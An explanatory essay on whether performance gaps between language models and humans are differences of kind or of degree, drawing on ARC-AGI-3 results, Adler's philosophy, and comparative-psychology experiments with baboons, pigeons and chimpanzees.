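# Judging whether gaps between language models and humans are differences of kind or of degree

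## What does it mean for a gap to be one of kind or of degree?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often do better or worse than people at the same task. Some researchers who find such a gap conclude that the models lack a capacity that people have, while others conclude that the models have the same capacity but less of it.

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. People can solve every game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry only its own written notes from one move to the next. The testers then let the model keep its earlier reasoning as well, condensed once it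 grew long. With this change, it scored 98.6 per cent at the same effort setting and 99.9 per cent at a lower one. On 96 per cent of the levels, it needed fewer moves than the median person who had completed them. When it scored 62.7 per cent, the model may have lacked something that people have, had less of it, or had all of it but no chance to use it.

A language model works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation, which update each token's numbers using information from the tokens before it. It then produces a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters,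 until these predictions fit an enormous body of text. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer, and many models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Much of the progress has come from scale, meaning more parameters and more text. Nobody writes a procedure for adding, or for following a story, into the program. The model acquires whatever procedure it uses during training, and researchers have to discover it afterwards.

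### Darwin's claim and Adler's distinction

The choice between less of a capacity and none of it is an old one in the study of animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) Charles Darwin granted that humans far surpass even the most advanced animals in mind, but called the difference "certainly one of degree and not of kind". Darwin's ground was that memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and even reason turn up in animals, at least in an incipient state. The sentences that follow are more careful than the famous one. Suppose, Darwin allowed, that self-consciousness and abstraction do belong to humans alone. They may still be incidental results of other faculties that humans have in a highly advanced form, which themselves owe most to the long use of language. An ability that only one species has could thus come from having more of what both have. (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, in *Darwin's mistake*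 (2008), reject Darwin's claim and argue for a deep break between human and animal minds.)

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler based a definition on Darwin's concession. The opening chapter of his 1967 book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, reissued as *The Question About Man* (2011), sets out to compare human beings with everything else on earth, including computers and robots. Adler called this a mixed question because experiments supply the evidence, but someone must first work out which answers are possible and what would count in favour of each.

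On Adler's account, two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as a long runway has more length than a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't. Adler called a difference in kind superficial if it rests on an underlying difference of degree. Ice and liquid water, for example, behave quite differently, but the underlying difference is only in how vigorously the same molecules move. Economos (1968) put this idea in logical form in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a paper for the RAND Corporation: one thing has property Q and the other lacks it because the first is above a critical value of some quantity P and the second is below it. A difference in kind is radical when no such threshold adequately explains it, even if a certain amount of P is necessary for Q. Adler also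 warned that a difference of degree can look like a difference in kind when the gap is wide and nobody has an example of anything in between.

Economos found the scheme loose. Under it, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, so a difference in kind need not be deep. Every individual also differs radically from every other, simply by being that individual, unless one restricts which properties count. Adler admitted a further difficulty in a later book, *Intellect* (reissued 2020). He had no safe example of a radical difference outside the human case, because for any candidate somebody would probably find an underlying difference of degree.

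Adler thought humans differ radically from other animals because conceptual thought needs something immaterial. That makes "radical" a poor word for comparing a brain with a computer program. Adler also believed that human brains have a speech area that other animals' brains lack, but declined to classify this difference. When one system has a part that another lacks, the difference is physical but not a matter of amount, because enlarging the other parts will not supply the missing one.

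We can say that two systems differ in degree when they run the same component processes in different amounts or with different settings. They differ in kind when one has a component process that the other lacks, so changing amounts or settings would not make them alike. A threshold difference, which Adler calls a superficial difference in kind, is a new ability that appears when an underlying quantity passes a critical value. Two systems can differ in all three ways at once, in different components. As Adler observed, the many respects in which humans and animals differ only in degree are no argument against their also differing in kind.

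### One gap and four explanations

A test score is poor evidence for choosing among these possibilities, because it depends on several things at once. A simple scheme has three ingredients:

chance of a right answer = *a* × *s*(*c* − *d*)

Here *c* is the amount of the capacity and *d* is the difficulty of the item, measured on the same scale. The function *s* is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises from 0 to 1 as capacity increases relative to difficulty. The probability that no auxiliary factor makes the system fail is *a*. An auxiliary factor is anything other than the tested capacity that can cause failure, such as an awkward answer format or too little room for calculation.

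Suppose people score 90 per cent on a test of long multiplication and a model scores 60. For people, let *a* be 1 and *c* − *d* be 2.2, which gives 0.90. The model's score has at least four explanations.

The model may have the full human capacity but face an obstacle that spoils a third of its answers, which lowers its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60. It may instead have no obstacle but less capacity, with *c* − *d* at 0.4, which also gives 0.60. Or it may have every step of the procedure but hold too few intermediate results for the steps to produce anything useful, and get its 60 per cent from products it remembers from its training text, which would be a threshold difference. Finally, it may rely on remembered products because it has no process for carrying a digit from one column to the next, which would be a difference of kind.

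On the original test nothing distinguishes the four. They come apart when somebody changes the conditions.

| Explanation of the 60 per cent | Fresh numbers, absent from training | Obstacle removed, original items | Underlying quantity raised, fresh numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capacity, with an obstacle | 60 | 90 | at most 67 |
| Difference of degree | 60 | 60 | climbs smoothly |
| Threshold difference | near 0 | 60 | near 0, then a jump |
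| Difference of kind | near 0 | 60 | near 0 throughout |

Easier items also help to separate an obstacle from a shortage of capacity. Lowering the difficulty by 1.8 brings the model with less capacity to 90 per cent, but the obstructed model can never exceed 67 per cent, however easy the items become. Real cases will be less clear, since a model may have both an obstacle and a shortage.

The cases in the last two rows of the table look the same until somebody raises the underlying quantity. A jump then refutes the claim that a component was missing, but the absence of a jump doesn't confirm it, because the threshold may be higher still. Adler accepted much the same asymmetry for the claim that humans differ radically from everything else. In *Mortimer Adler lectures; The difference it makes, part 2*, a lecture from the series behind the book, he treated Alan Turing's conversation game as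 the decisive test. A machine that could play its part would falsify the claim, while repeated failures would only make the claim more credible. Fluent conversation with machines is now ordinary, and by Adler's rule that counts heavily against a radical difference. It doesn't show whether the machines and their users share component processes, because very different procedures might produce equally good conversation.

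The puzzle games fit the top row best. With notes alone, GPT-6 Astra's score depended strongly on how much reasoning the testers allowed, rising from 17.5 per cent at the low setting to 62.7 at the maximum. When the model kept its earlier reasoning, it scored 98.0 and 98.6 at the same two settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning retained and condensed, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past level one. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent on the whole test when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

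Some observers draw the opposite conclusion. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness, the software that passes each game state to the model and stores what the model may keep. Which reading is right depends on the capacity being measured, because a factor is auxiliary only relative to a particular capacity. If the capacity is working out the rules of an unknown game, then losing one's own reasoning between moves is an obstacle that the human players did not face, and the harness supplied no rules or plans. If it is judging what will be worth remembering, then choosing what to write in the notes is part of the test, and the lower score, from notes alone, is the fair one. ARC Prize publishes both scores and believes that a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone. It treats another setup, in which the model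 could write and run its own code, as a measure of model and tools together, because the human players had no such tools.

### Performance, competence and levels of description

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance from competence, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) adapt it to machines in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student can do well by cheating, or know the material and fail from nerves. Fair conditions let the relevant mechanism work and rule out success by luck, such as when the right answers happen to be common tokens.

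Millière and Rathkopf overstate their case when they complain that language model researchers argue only from bad performance to missing competence. Keller and Eisenmann collect several studies that argue from a model's success to a human-like capacity. But Millière and Rathkopf are right that researchers who do infer missing competence from a model's bad performance apply a double standard, since nobody would draw that conclusion about a nervous student.

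Knowing a system's competence doesn't tell us how the system works. The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels of description. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, including how it represents the problem. The implementational level describes the material that carries out the procedure. A schoolchild, an abacus and a pocket calculator can all produce correct sums, so they are alike at the computational level, but their procedures and materials differ.

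Differences of degree and kind, as defined above, belong to the algorithmic level, because component processes are parts of a procedure. Two systems that give the same answers may therefore still differ in kind, and the contrast between neurons and silicon chips does not by itself establish a difference in kind. It is hard to decide how finely to divide a procedure, because on a sufficiently fine description no two people add in the same way. The algorithmic level is also the least understood level in language models. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers understand the hardware and the matrix multiplications very well, and set the training objective themselves, but cannot tell from these how a model arrives at a particular answer.

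### Differences that are not differences of capacity

Some proposed differences between people and machines are not covered by the discussion so far. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, so others can challenge it, demand reasons and impose sanctions. A language model produces sentences without being in any such relation to others. The people who receive its output decide whether it is correct and how much standing it has, and they alone answer for the consequences. Fenoglio says that these conditions hold however capable the model becomes, because the criterion concerns a position in a social practice: "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion." Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

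Two surgeons of equal skill, one licensed and one struck off, differ in this way. The difference matters a great deal for liability, but comparing their operations would not reveal it. Fenoglio's argument is less convincing when applied to general intelligence, which the paper also lists among the properties that language models cannot have. If "general intelligence" means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, then it is a capacity, and tests can provide evidence about it.

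Claims about origin and body can also be either definitional or testable. Someone may hold that only a creature that evolved, or that has living tissue, can understand anything. Millière and Rathkopf object that defining a competence by its biological material leaves nothing to investigate. But a claim that lacking a body causes a gap can be tested. For example, a model trained on text alone has never looked through a transparent bag, and might therefore fail to infer that a character in a story can see what is inside. Keller and Eisenmann report a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues in which spelling out such implications removed many of the models' errors. In those cases, the lack of eyes had left the models without knowledge that a sentence or two could supply.

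### The all-or-nothing objection

Keller and Eisenmann also object that many critics frame the question as if thought were binary, so that a system either has it at the human level or does not have it at all. On that assumption, any sizeable gap between people and models proves that the models lack thought, and critics can dismiss every success as memorisation. Keller and Eisenmann respond with evidence that cognitive capacities lie on a continuum and vary even among people.

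The objection rules out a bad inference, but it does not show that the gaps are differences of degree, because a continuum of scores can hide a missing component. For example, scores on a test of colour discrimination vary gradually across the population, even though some people lack one of the three types of colour receptor. Someone who thinks a system either has a component or lacks it also need not treat every gap as a missing component, since a system can have the component and fail for another reason.

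Keller and Eisenmann's two examples also differ in strength. One is a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, which Keller and Eisenmann describe as concluding from failures on scaled-up logic puzzles that reasoning models do not think. The objection applies here, because making puzzles larger raises the difficulty *d*, and enough difficulty drives any score towards zero, including a person's. The other is a 2023 paper by Ullman, who changed a detail in stories that test whether a reader can follow a character's false belief, so that the belief was no longer false. GPT-3.5 often answered as if nothing had changed. This is closer to trying fresh numbers on the multiplication test, where a system that has the capacity should score as well as before, while one that relies on familiar wording should score worse. It is better evidence that a capacity is absent than a gap in scores alone, though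 the errors that Pi and colleagues traced to missing knowledge about transparent bags weaken it. Ullman wrote only that what the models contained was "probably not Theory-of-Mind".

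## How did research on animals try to tell kind from degree?

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, often see an animal pass a test, but the animal cannot explain how it did so. In 2008 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's case against Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree, with replies from other researchers. The two sides mostly agreed about which tests animals had passed but disagreed about what goes on inside an animal that passes.

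Penn and colleagues grant that animals notice and use many relations. For example, a monkey may treat two others as kin because they spend time together. But Penn and colleagues argue that only humans reason about the relations themselves. A person can notice that *mother of* and *father of* are similar relations, whoever the parents and children are. Psychologists call a relation between relations a higher-order relation. Penn and colleagues hypothesize that only humans reinterpret what they perceive in terms of higher-order relations, and that much of human language, causal reasoning and insight into other minds depends on this ability.

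### Tests of same and different

In the same-different task, an animal sees two items and learns to respond one way if they match and another way if they don't. The experimenter then tests the animal with new items to find out whether it has learned a general rule or only memorized a set of pictures.

In relational match-to-sample, which is usually harder, the sample is a pair of items and the animal chooses between two other pairs. If the sample is AA, the right choice is BB and the wrong one is CD. If the sample is EF, the right choice is GH and the wrong one is JJ. The sample shares no item with either choice, so looking for a familiar shape does not help. The animal apparently has to see that two pairs contain the same relation, so many researchers regarded the task as a basic form of analogy.

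In 1983 the psychologist David Premack reported that only language-trained chimpanzees passed these tasks. Other animals soon passed them too. Penn and colleagues list parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons that passed same-different tests with two items. Chimpanzees with some experience of using tokens as symbols passed relational matching with pairs, as did three orangutans and a gorilla with no symbol training. Baboons and pigeons passed versions in which each display held many items.

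Penn and colleagues accepted these successes but argued that neither task could reveal a grasp of higher-order relations, even in principle. An animal could pass both by judging how varied a display looks. It would pick the less varied of the two choices when shown AA and the more varied one when shown EF. To do this, it must estimate variety and learn a rule, but it doesn't need to understand sameness as a relation. The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues call such a shortcut "conceptual chunking", in which the subject compresses a relation into a single quantity and loses track of its parts.

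### Variety as a quantity

To test this explanation, researchers needed a measure of variety. They used entropy, from Claude Shannon's theory of information:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the display that belongs to the *i*-th type of item. If all 16 icons are identical, there is one type with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits. If all 16 icons differ, each type has a share of 1/16, whose base-2 logarithm is −4, so the entropy is 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits. If a display has only two icons and they differ, each type has a share of 1/2, so the entropy is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 bit.

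| Display | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Any number of identical items | 0 |
| AAAB | 0.81 |
| AB or AABB | 1 |
| AABC | 1.5 |
| ABCD | 2 |
| 16 different items | 4 |

Young and Wasserman (1997), in *Entropy Detection by Pigeons*, trained pigeons to tell arrays of identical icons from arrays of different ones, then showed them mixtures. The birds' choices followed the entropy of the mixtures more closely than rival measures. Wasserman, Fagot and Young (2001), in *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, found that six baboons were also strongly sensitive to how varied a mixed display was.

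Pigeons and baboons also find same-different tasks much easier with 16 items than with 2. This would be odd if they compared items one by one, since 2 items need only one comparison. It makes sense if they judge variety, because "same" and "different" displays differ in entropy, a measure of variety, by 4 bits with 16 items but only 1 bit with 2.

### What happened when the sample shrank

For relational matching, Penn and colleagues rely most on an experiment by Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001), *Discriminating the Relation Between Relations*. It trained four subjects, two baboons and two humans, on displays of 16 pictures that were either all the same or all different. The baboons learned to choose the display with the same relation as the sample, and kept doing so when the sample contained new pictures.

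The experimenters then reduced the sample from 16 pictures to 2. The humans performed about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two pictures were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. The entropy account explains this difference. Two identical pictures have an entropy of 0 bits, the same as 16 identical ones, so nothing has changed for an animal that judges variety. Two different pictures have an entropy of only 1 bit, while the animal had learned to expect the 4 bits of 16 different ones.

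An overall score would have hidden this difference. Suppose a baboon gets 90 per cent of "same" trials right and 50 per cent of "different" ones, for an average of 70 per cent. An animal that understands the relation but makes mistakes on all kinds of trial could have the same average, and a pass mark of 65 per cent would treat the two alike. The experiment separates them because the two candidate processes lead to different errors when the sample shrinks. Psychologists call a pattern of errors that identifies the underlying process a signature.

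The simple comparison doesn't rule out one rival explanation. A baboon might understand the relation but fail to apply it to small samples about half the time, and choose "same" whenever it is unsure. It would then do well on "same" trials and score about 50 per cent on "different" ones. Fagot and colleagues therefore had good reason to vary the number of pictures and to mix same and different pictures in one sample. They concluded from all these conditions that entropy plays a key role in the baboons' behaviour.

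The entropy account also needs an extra assumption to fit the result. The choice displays still had entropies of 0 and 4 bits, and 1 bit is closer to 0, so a baboon that picked the nearest entropy should have chosen the "same" display almost every time and scored far below chance on "different" trials. The baboons scored at chance, which implies that their boundary between the two answers lay near 1 bit. But if the boundary can lie there, it can also lie just above 0, and an animal with that boundary would treat any variety as "different", as most people do. The humans and the baboons might therefore have used the same process with different boundaries, which would be a difference of degree.

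The experiment is good evidence about how the two baboons solved the task, but much weaker evidence that humans solve it by a process baboons lack. Fagot and colleagues wrote only that additional processes "may participate in human conceptualization". Wasserman and Young (2021) later concluded in *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization* that human adults use entropy too.

The comparison is weaker still because it used only two subjects of each species. Many trials can establish how one baboon or person behaves, but not how much baboons or people differ from one another. In a similar task, up to a fifth of the human participants matched mainly by entropy. If one person in five does this, there is a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that a random pair will include no such person, so the two humans tested could easily have made people seem more uniform than they are.

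### Experience, words and symbols

Several critics thought Penn and colleagues had compared creatures with very different upbringings. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, notes that newborn humans, like newly hatched pigeons, are clumsy, cannot speak and show no sign of reasoning about higher-order relations. The infants will later acquire this ability, but nobody knows which experiences they need for it, and pigeons may never have had those experiences. An adult pigeon's failure is therefore poor evidence that pigeons could not learn to reason this way.

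Penn and colleagues answer that no brain matures without experience, and that their claim is about the potential each species starts with. They point out that even the most intensively trained parrots and dolphins remain far behind an ordinary child. This reply is reasonable for parrots and dolphins, although their training may still have left out whatever matters. Wasserman's objection also has a weakness, because no animal's failure can count against the hidden ability until someone specifies the missing experience.

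Gentner and Christie (2008) say the animals differ from humans in lacking words or other symbols for relations. They cite a study of five chimpanzees on relational matching with pairs. Four had learned symbols for same and different or for numbers, and only those four passed. Human three-year-olds choose at random on the same task, but do far better if the experimenter uses a word such as "double", or even an invented word, for the relation. In another experiment, preschool children found matching positions on two three-tiered stands more easily after hearing words such as "top", "middle" and "bottom". They kept the advantage days later, even though nobody repeated the words.

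Gentner and colleagues studied deaf children in Turkey who had no access to a conventional language and had invented their own signs, apparently without consistent terms for spatial relations. These children did substantially worse on the three-tiered stands than hearing children who had matched them on a simpler spatial task. Gentner and Christie infer that humans and other animals differ in degree, and that learning and culture make the difference large.

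The chimpanzee study is weak evidence for this conclusion because its comparison group was a single animal. The orangutans and the gorilla passed without symbols, which suggests that symbols help but are not necessary. The evidence from children is stronger because the experimenters changed only the words in the task.

Penn and colleagues reply that a pair of different items still has 1 bit more entropy than a pair of identical ones, so learning symbols may have made the chimpanzees more attentive to small differences in variety, or moved their boundary closer to the human one. But this would also explain why a word helps a three-year-old. The children's success would then be no better evidence of higher-order reasoning than the chimpanzees'.

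Lupyan (2008) suggests how modest differences could lead to a large one. Humans may have somewhat better memory, imitation, shared attention and sequence learning than other animals. Together, these abilities let humans invent and learn symbol systems, which then change how they think. The proposal develops Darwin's suggestion that abstraction might be a by-product of other faculties.

Lupyan also thinks Penn and colleagues overestimate how well humans reason about relations. Adults often miss an analogy because superficial similarities mislead them, as Holyoak's own early work with Mary Gick had shown. A patient who had severe difficulty finding words performed like a four- or five-year-old on relational tasks, and improved when the experimenters supplied meaningful labels.

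These replies concern where the human ability comes from, but whether a difference is one of kind or degree depends on what the two minds contain now. Suppose that language gives a child a new way of representing relations that no other animal acquires. The adult human would then have a component process that adult chimpanzees lack, even if the two species had started out with the same components in different amounts. Penn and colleagues agree that people need language and culture to develop their full relational ability, and claim only that no other animal is born able to benefit from them in this way.

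### Later results with monkeys

One finding was hard to explain with the entropy account from the start. Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming, replying to Penn and colleagues, described rhesus monkeys that had learned to tell six identical items from six different ones. When the experimenters gradually reduced the displays to two items, the monkeys did as well as before on both kinds of trial, which should not happen if they were judging variety. Yet the same monkeys failed relational matching over thousands of trials. If one estimate of variety is enough for both tasks, an animal that has mastered the first with pairs should be able to learn the second. Penn and colleagues answered that matching may take more computation or a finer sensitivity to variety. Either could be true, but neither follows from the entropy account, and with both added, the account is consistent with whether an animal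 succeeds or fails.

Three years later, monkeys did pass the version with pairs. In *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons (Papio papio) in Two-by-Two-Item Analogy Problems*, Fagot and Thompson (2011) gave it to 29 baboons. Six learned it, and five of those transferred the rule to new shapes. They succeeded even when the wrong pair contained one of the sample's shapes, so they were not simply looking for a familiar item. In *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011) found relational matching in capuchins, which are more distantly related to apes than baboons are. These results largely refute the idea that only apes and humans can pass. They do not refute the entropy account, because a "same" pair and a "different" pair still differ by 1 bit of entropy.

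Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, designed a test to meet that objection. Eight baboons and eight humans first learned to match one display of four identical shapes with another, and one display of four different shapes with another. The experimenters then added mixed samples and rewarded most choices, right or wrong, to avoid teaching an answer. A subject that chooses the display closest in entropy should match AAAB (0.81 bits) with the "same" display (0 bits) rather than the "different" display (2 bits). It should have no preference for AABB (1 bit), which is equally far from both.

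Baboons and humans instead matched both kinds of sample with "different" more often than chance. Neither species had a reliable preference when the odd shape was at one end of the row, as in AAAB. Flemming and colleagues concluded that baboons, like humans, sort relations into categories.

The result rules out that the baboons picked the nearest entropy, but they could still have used an entropy boundary somewhere below 0.81 bits. They could have learned such a boundary from relational matching with pairs, which all eight had recently mastered and in which a display of 1 bit counts as "different". They also still answered "different" more often as entropy rose. Penn and colleagues had already objected in 2008 that dividing a scale of variety into two categories does not require higher-order reasoning. But they had also claimed that only humans draw a sharp line between no variety and any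 variety, and these baboons drew nearly the same line.

Entropy doesn't fully explain animals' performance either. *Relational Matching in Baboons (Papio papio) With Reduced Grouping Requirements* describes six baboons that learned to match pairs of touching colour patches and transferred the rule to new colours. Their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters put a gap between the patches, although a gap doesn't change entropy. The baboons had apparently relied on seeing each pair as a single figure. They overcame the problem with further training, so stopping at the first failure would have meant underestimating what they could learn.

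### Tests that variety cannot solve

If the usual tasks cannot separate the hypotheses, researchers need tasks that can't be solved by judging how varied the items are. Same and different are symmetrical relations, so the order of the items in a pair like AB doesn't matter. The relation in "John loves Mary" is not symmetrical, because it matters who loves whom. Penn and colleagues call the positions in a relation like this roles, and they reserve the word "analogy" for matching roles across situations that look unlike each other.

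By this standard, the best evidence came from Sarah, a chimpanzee trained by Premack's group. In 1981 her trainers reported that she could complete analogies between geometric figures, such as "large triangle is to small triangle as large crescent is to small crescent". Follow-up tests published in 2001 showed that she was counting how many features changed within each pair. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill, because each involved two changes. Thompson and Flemming regard matching the counts as a formal kind of analogy. Penn and colleagues disagree because the count ignores which features changed and how. Sarah had also judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin is to a tin opener, but by 2008 neither she nor any other animal had repeated that success.

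Wasserman had complained that Penn and colleagues named no behaviour that would change their minds. In their reply, they proposed experiments that could prove them wrong. In one, a dolphin watches a trainer put a ball into a basket. The dolphin has a small basket, a larger box, and a ball too big for either. If it copies by appearance, it will try to put the ball into the basket. If it copies the roles of container and contents, it will put the basket into the box. In another experiment, an animal watches someone open a container by pushing three buttons in the order 2-1-3, and then gets a container with three bolts that open in the same order. A sense of variety would not help with either problem. Penn and colleagues add that a single success would be weak evidence, because an animal might succeed by chance or by following some rule about appearances, so it would have to succeed across many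 different relations.

They also proposed picture puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people find the piece that completes a pattern. They expected that many animals, including pigeons, would solve puzzles that require no relation, and that some might solve puzzles that require one. They predicted that no animal would solve puzzles that require considering two or more relations together.

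Failure at two relations would not by itself show that an animal lacked a component of relational reasoning. Halford and colleagues hold that such reasoning depends on working memory, which keeps information available during a task, because a reasoner has to assign each element to a slot there and keep the assignments apart. Penn and colleagues accept this as a prerequisite and expect many animals to pass simple tests of it. An animal that can handle one relation but not two might have the whole process but too few slots, which would make the gap a threshold difference.

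### A difference of kind made of degrees

Penn and colleagues describe the gap in terms of degree. Their standard is a physical symbol system, a device that builds complex representations out of separate symbols and applies rules to the structure of those representations. Such a system represents *loves* in the same way whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. They say that no brain meets this standard perfectly, and that the discontinuity lies in "the degree to which human and nonhuman animals are able to approximate" it. Wasserman asked whether they could argue for a difference in kind and then describe one of degree.

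Penn and colleagues replied by appealing to Marr's levels. They argued that minds differ in degree in how closely their representations approximate a symbol system, and that these differences produce different kinds of reasoning at the level of what minds can do. That claim alone would describe a threshold difference, like the one between ice and water, but Penn and colleagues reject that comparison. They deny that human and animal brains differ only in some single quantity such as size, and say that the gap is, in Adler's terms, more than superficial but less than radical. They also hypothesize that humans alone evolved an additional system for representing roles on top of the older ones. A system that only one species has is a difference of kind as this discussion uses the term.

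The two descriptions are compatible if "degree" refers to how many features of a symbol system a mind has. Penn and colleagues examine these features one at a time and find that animals have lasting representations of particular things and can combine them in new ways. They find no evidence that animals represent a role separately from whoever fills it. By their account, animals approximate some features less closely than humans do, and others "not at all". A mind can therefore fall short by a degree because it lacks a whole feature, just as a kitchen can be partly equipped because it has no refrigerator.

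Evolution does not settle the question either, because gradual change can still produce a new part. Penn and colleagues accept that the human mind evolved gradually, and say that if every creature that ever lived were still alive, there would be no real gap. As evidence that the ability to represent roles is a new part of the mind, they cite animals' failures and LISA, a computer model of analogy that Holyoak helped to build. LISA binds roles to their fillers by making units in a simulated neural network fire in synchrony. Because this ability was hard to build into a network, they infer that it probably did not arise from a larger brain alone. This is modest support, because it rests on how hard it was to engineer one kind of network, and they call LISA a rudimentary model that covers only a small part of human thought.

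## Should the simpler explanation of a model's success be preferred?

Judging how varied a display looks seems less sophisticated than reasoning about relations. If either ability would produce the same choices, many comparative psychologists would credit a baboon only with judging variety, following Morgan's Canon, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Some critics of language models similarly argue that a model that passes a reasoning test has merely predicted the next word or remembered the answer.

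### Morgan's Canon and killjoy explanations

Morgan wrote that we may "in no case" attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to one that stands "lower in the psychological scale". He put instinct at the bottom of this scale, learning by association in the middle and reason at the top. An animal that learns by association may begin to salivate at a sound that regularly precedes food, as Pavlov's dogs did, or repeat an action that was rewarded before.

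Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018) recount in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* that Morgan was reacting against Darwin and George Romanes, who used anecdotes about animals to support their view that human and animal minds are continuous. Morgan's terrier Tony shows how such anecdotes can mislead. A visitor who saw Tony open a garden gate might have thought that the dog understood gates, but Morgan had watched Tony's many earlier attempts, and trial and error was enough to explain his success.

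The Canon is still popular. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, quotes a description of it as "the most awesome weapon in animal psychology". In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, a survey of researchers in the field, over 70 per cent agreed that the Canon is important for interpreting experiments, although many of those who commented warned against applying it blindly. Morgan also qualified it. His 1903 version, quoted in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*, allows the higher interpretation if we already have independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

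The psychologist Sara Shettleworth defended low-level explanations in *Clever Animals and Killjoy Explanations in Comparative Psychology* (2010). A killjoy explanation attributes an impressive behaviour to processes simpler than the capacity claimed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives some of her examples. Crows that seem to solve a problem by insight may be drawing on their natural repertoire or following cues in their surroundings. Chimpanzees that seem to understand other minds may be following learned and innate rules about what to expect in social situations.

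Shettleworth also argued that simple, unconscious processes shared with other animals play a larger part in human behaviour than psychologists had expected. *Simple minds* (Heyes, 2012) collects evidence for this. How efficiently people learn associations helps predict their IQ, even when working memory and processing speed are taken into account. Further evidence comes from blocking, an effect characteristic of associative learning. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the tone predicts nothing new. People show the same effect when they learn what causes what, even in tasks that leave them no time to reflect.

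A killjoy explanation, which attributes a success to a simpler process, doesn't by itself show a difference from humans. If a crow solves a puzzle by association, and people usually do too, the crow lacks nothing that people usually use on that puzzle. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals against an inflated picture of human thought. Critics who say that a language model only matches patterns can make the same mistake, unless they have evidence that people solve the same item differently.

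### The sound of unwrapping

Heyes uses an experiment by Horner and colleagues to show how a killjoy explanation works. Six female chimpanzees took turns choosing plastic tokens from a bucket, with a partner in the next enclosure. One colour earned banana for both animals, and the other earned banana only for the chooser. The choosers more often picked the colour that fed both, but chose at random when the next enclosure was empty. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that chimpanzees are indifferent to each other's welfare.

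The banana came in paper that rustled loudly. Each chimpanzee heard the rustling just before she ate, so she may have come to like the sound itself. If she chose the token that fed both animals, she heard it twice, and if she chose the other token, she heard it once. When the next enclosure was empty, neither token produced any extra rustling, so this explanation also predicts that the preference would disappear.

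Heyes does not conclude that the chimpanzees were selfish. Researchers have found associative learning in every major group of vertebrates, so it is a possible explanation whenever an animal does something clever, but Heyes denies that it should be accepted by default. Researchers have to specify both explanations in enough detail that they predict different results, and then run the experiment. Two changes to the token test would make the predictions differ.

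| Change | If she cares about her partner | If she likes the rustling |
|---|---|---|
| The partner gets unwrapped banana, in full view | Still prefers to feed both | No preference |
| No partner, but one colour sets off a recording of rustling | No preference | Prefers that colour |

The unwrapped banana is the weaker test, because she might also have come to like the sight of another chimpanzee eating. If she works to hear the recording, she likes the sound, though she may also care about her partner.

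Some researchers have made the rival explanation precise enough to simulate. *What can associative learning do for planning?* describes a simulated associative learner that reproduced key patterns from two studies of planning, one with orangutans and bonobos and one with ravens. The paper concludes that associative learning can't yet be ruled out in these cases. A simulation can show that associative learning could have produced the results, but not that it did.

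### Simpler in what respect?

Heyes, drawing on the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, points out that an explanation can be simple in several ways. It may be easy to think of, assume few causes or adjustable parameters, need few repetitions of a process, require few evolutionary changes, put little load on memory, or explain similar behaviour in different species by similar processes. An associative explanation may do well on the number of causes but badly on memory and ease of use. Morgan rejected simplicity as a guide because the simplest explanation to think of is often that the animal reasons as we do.

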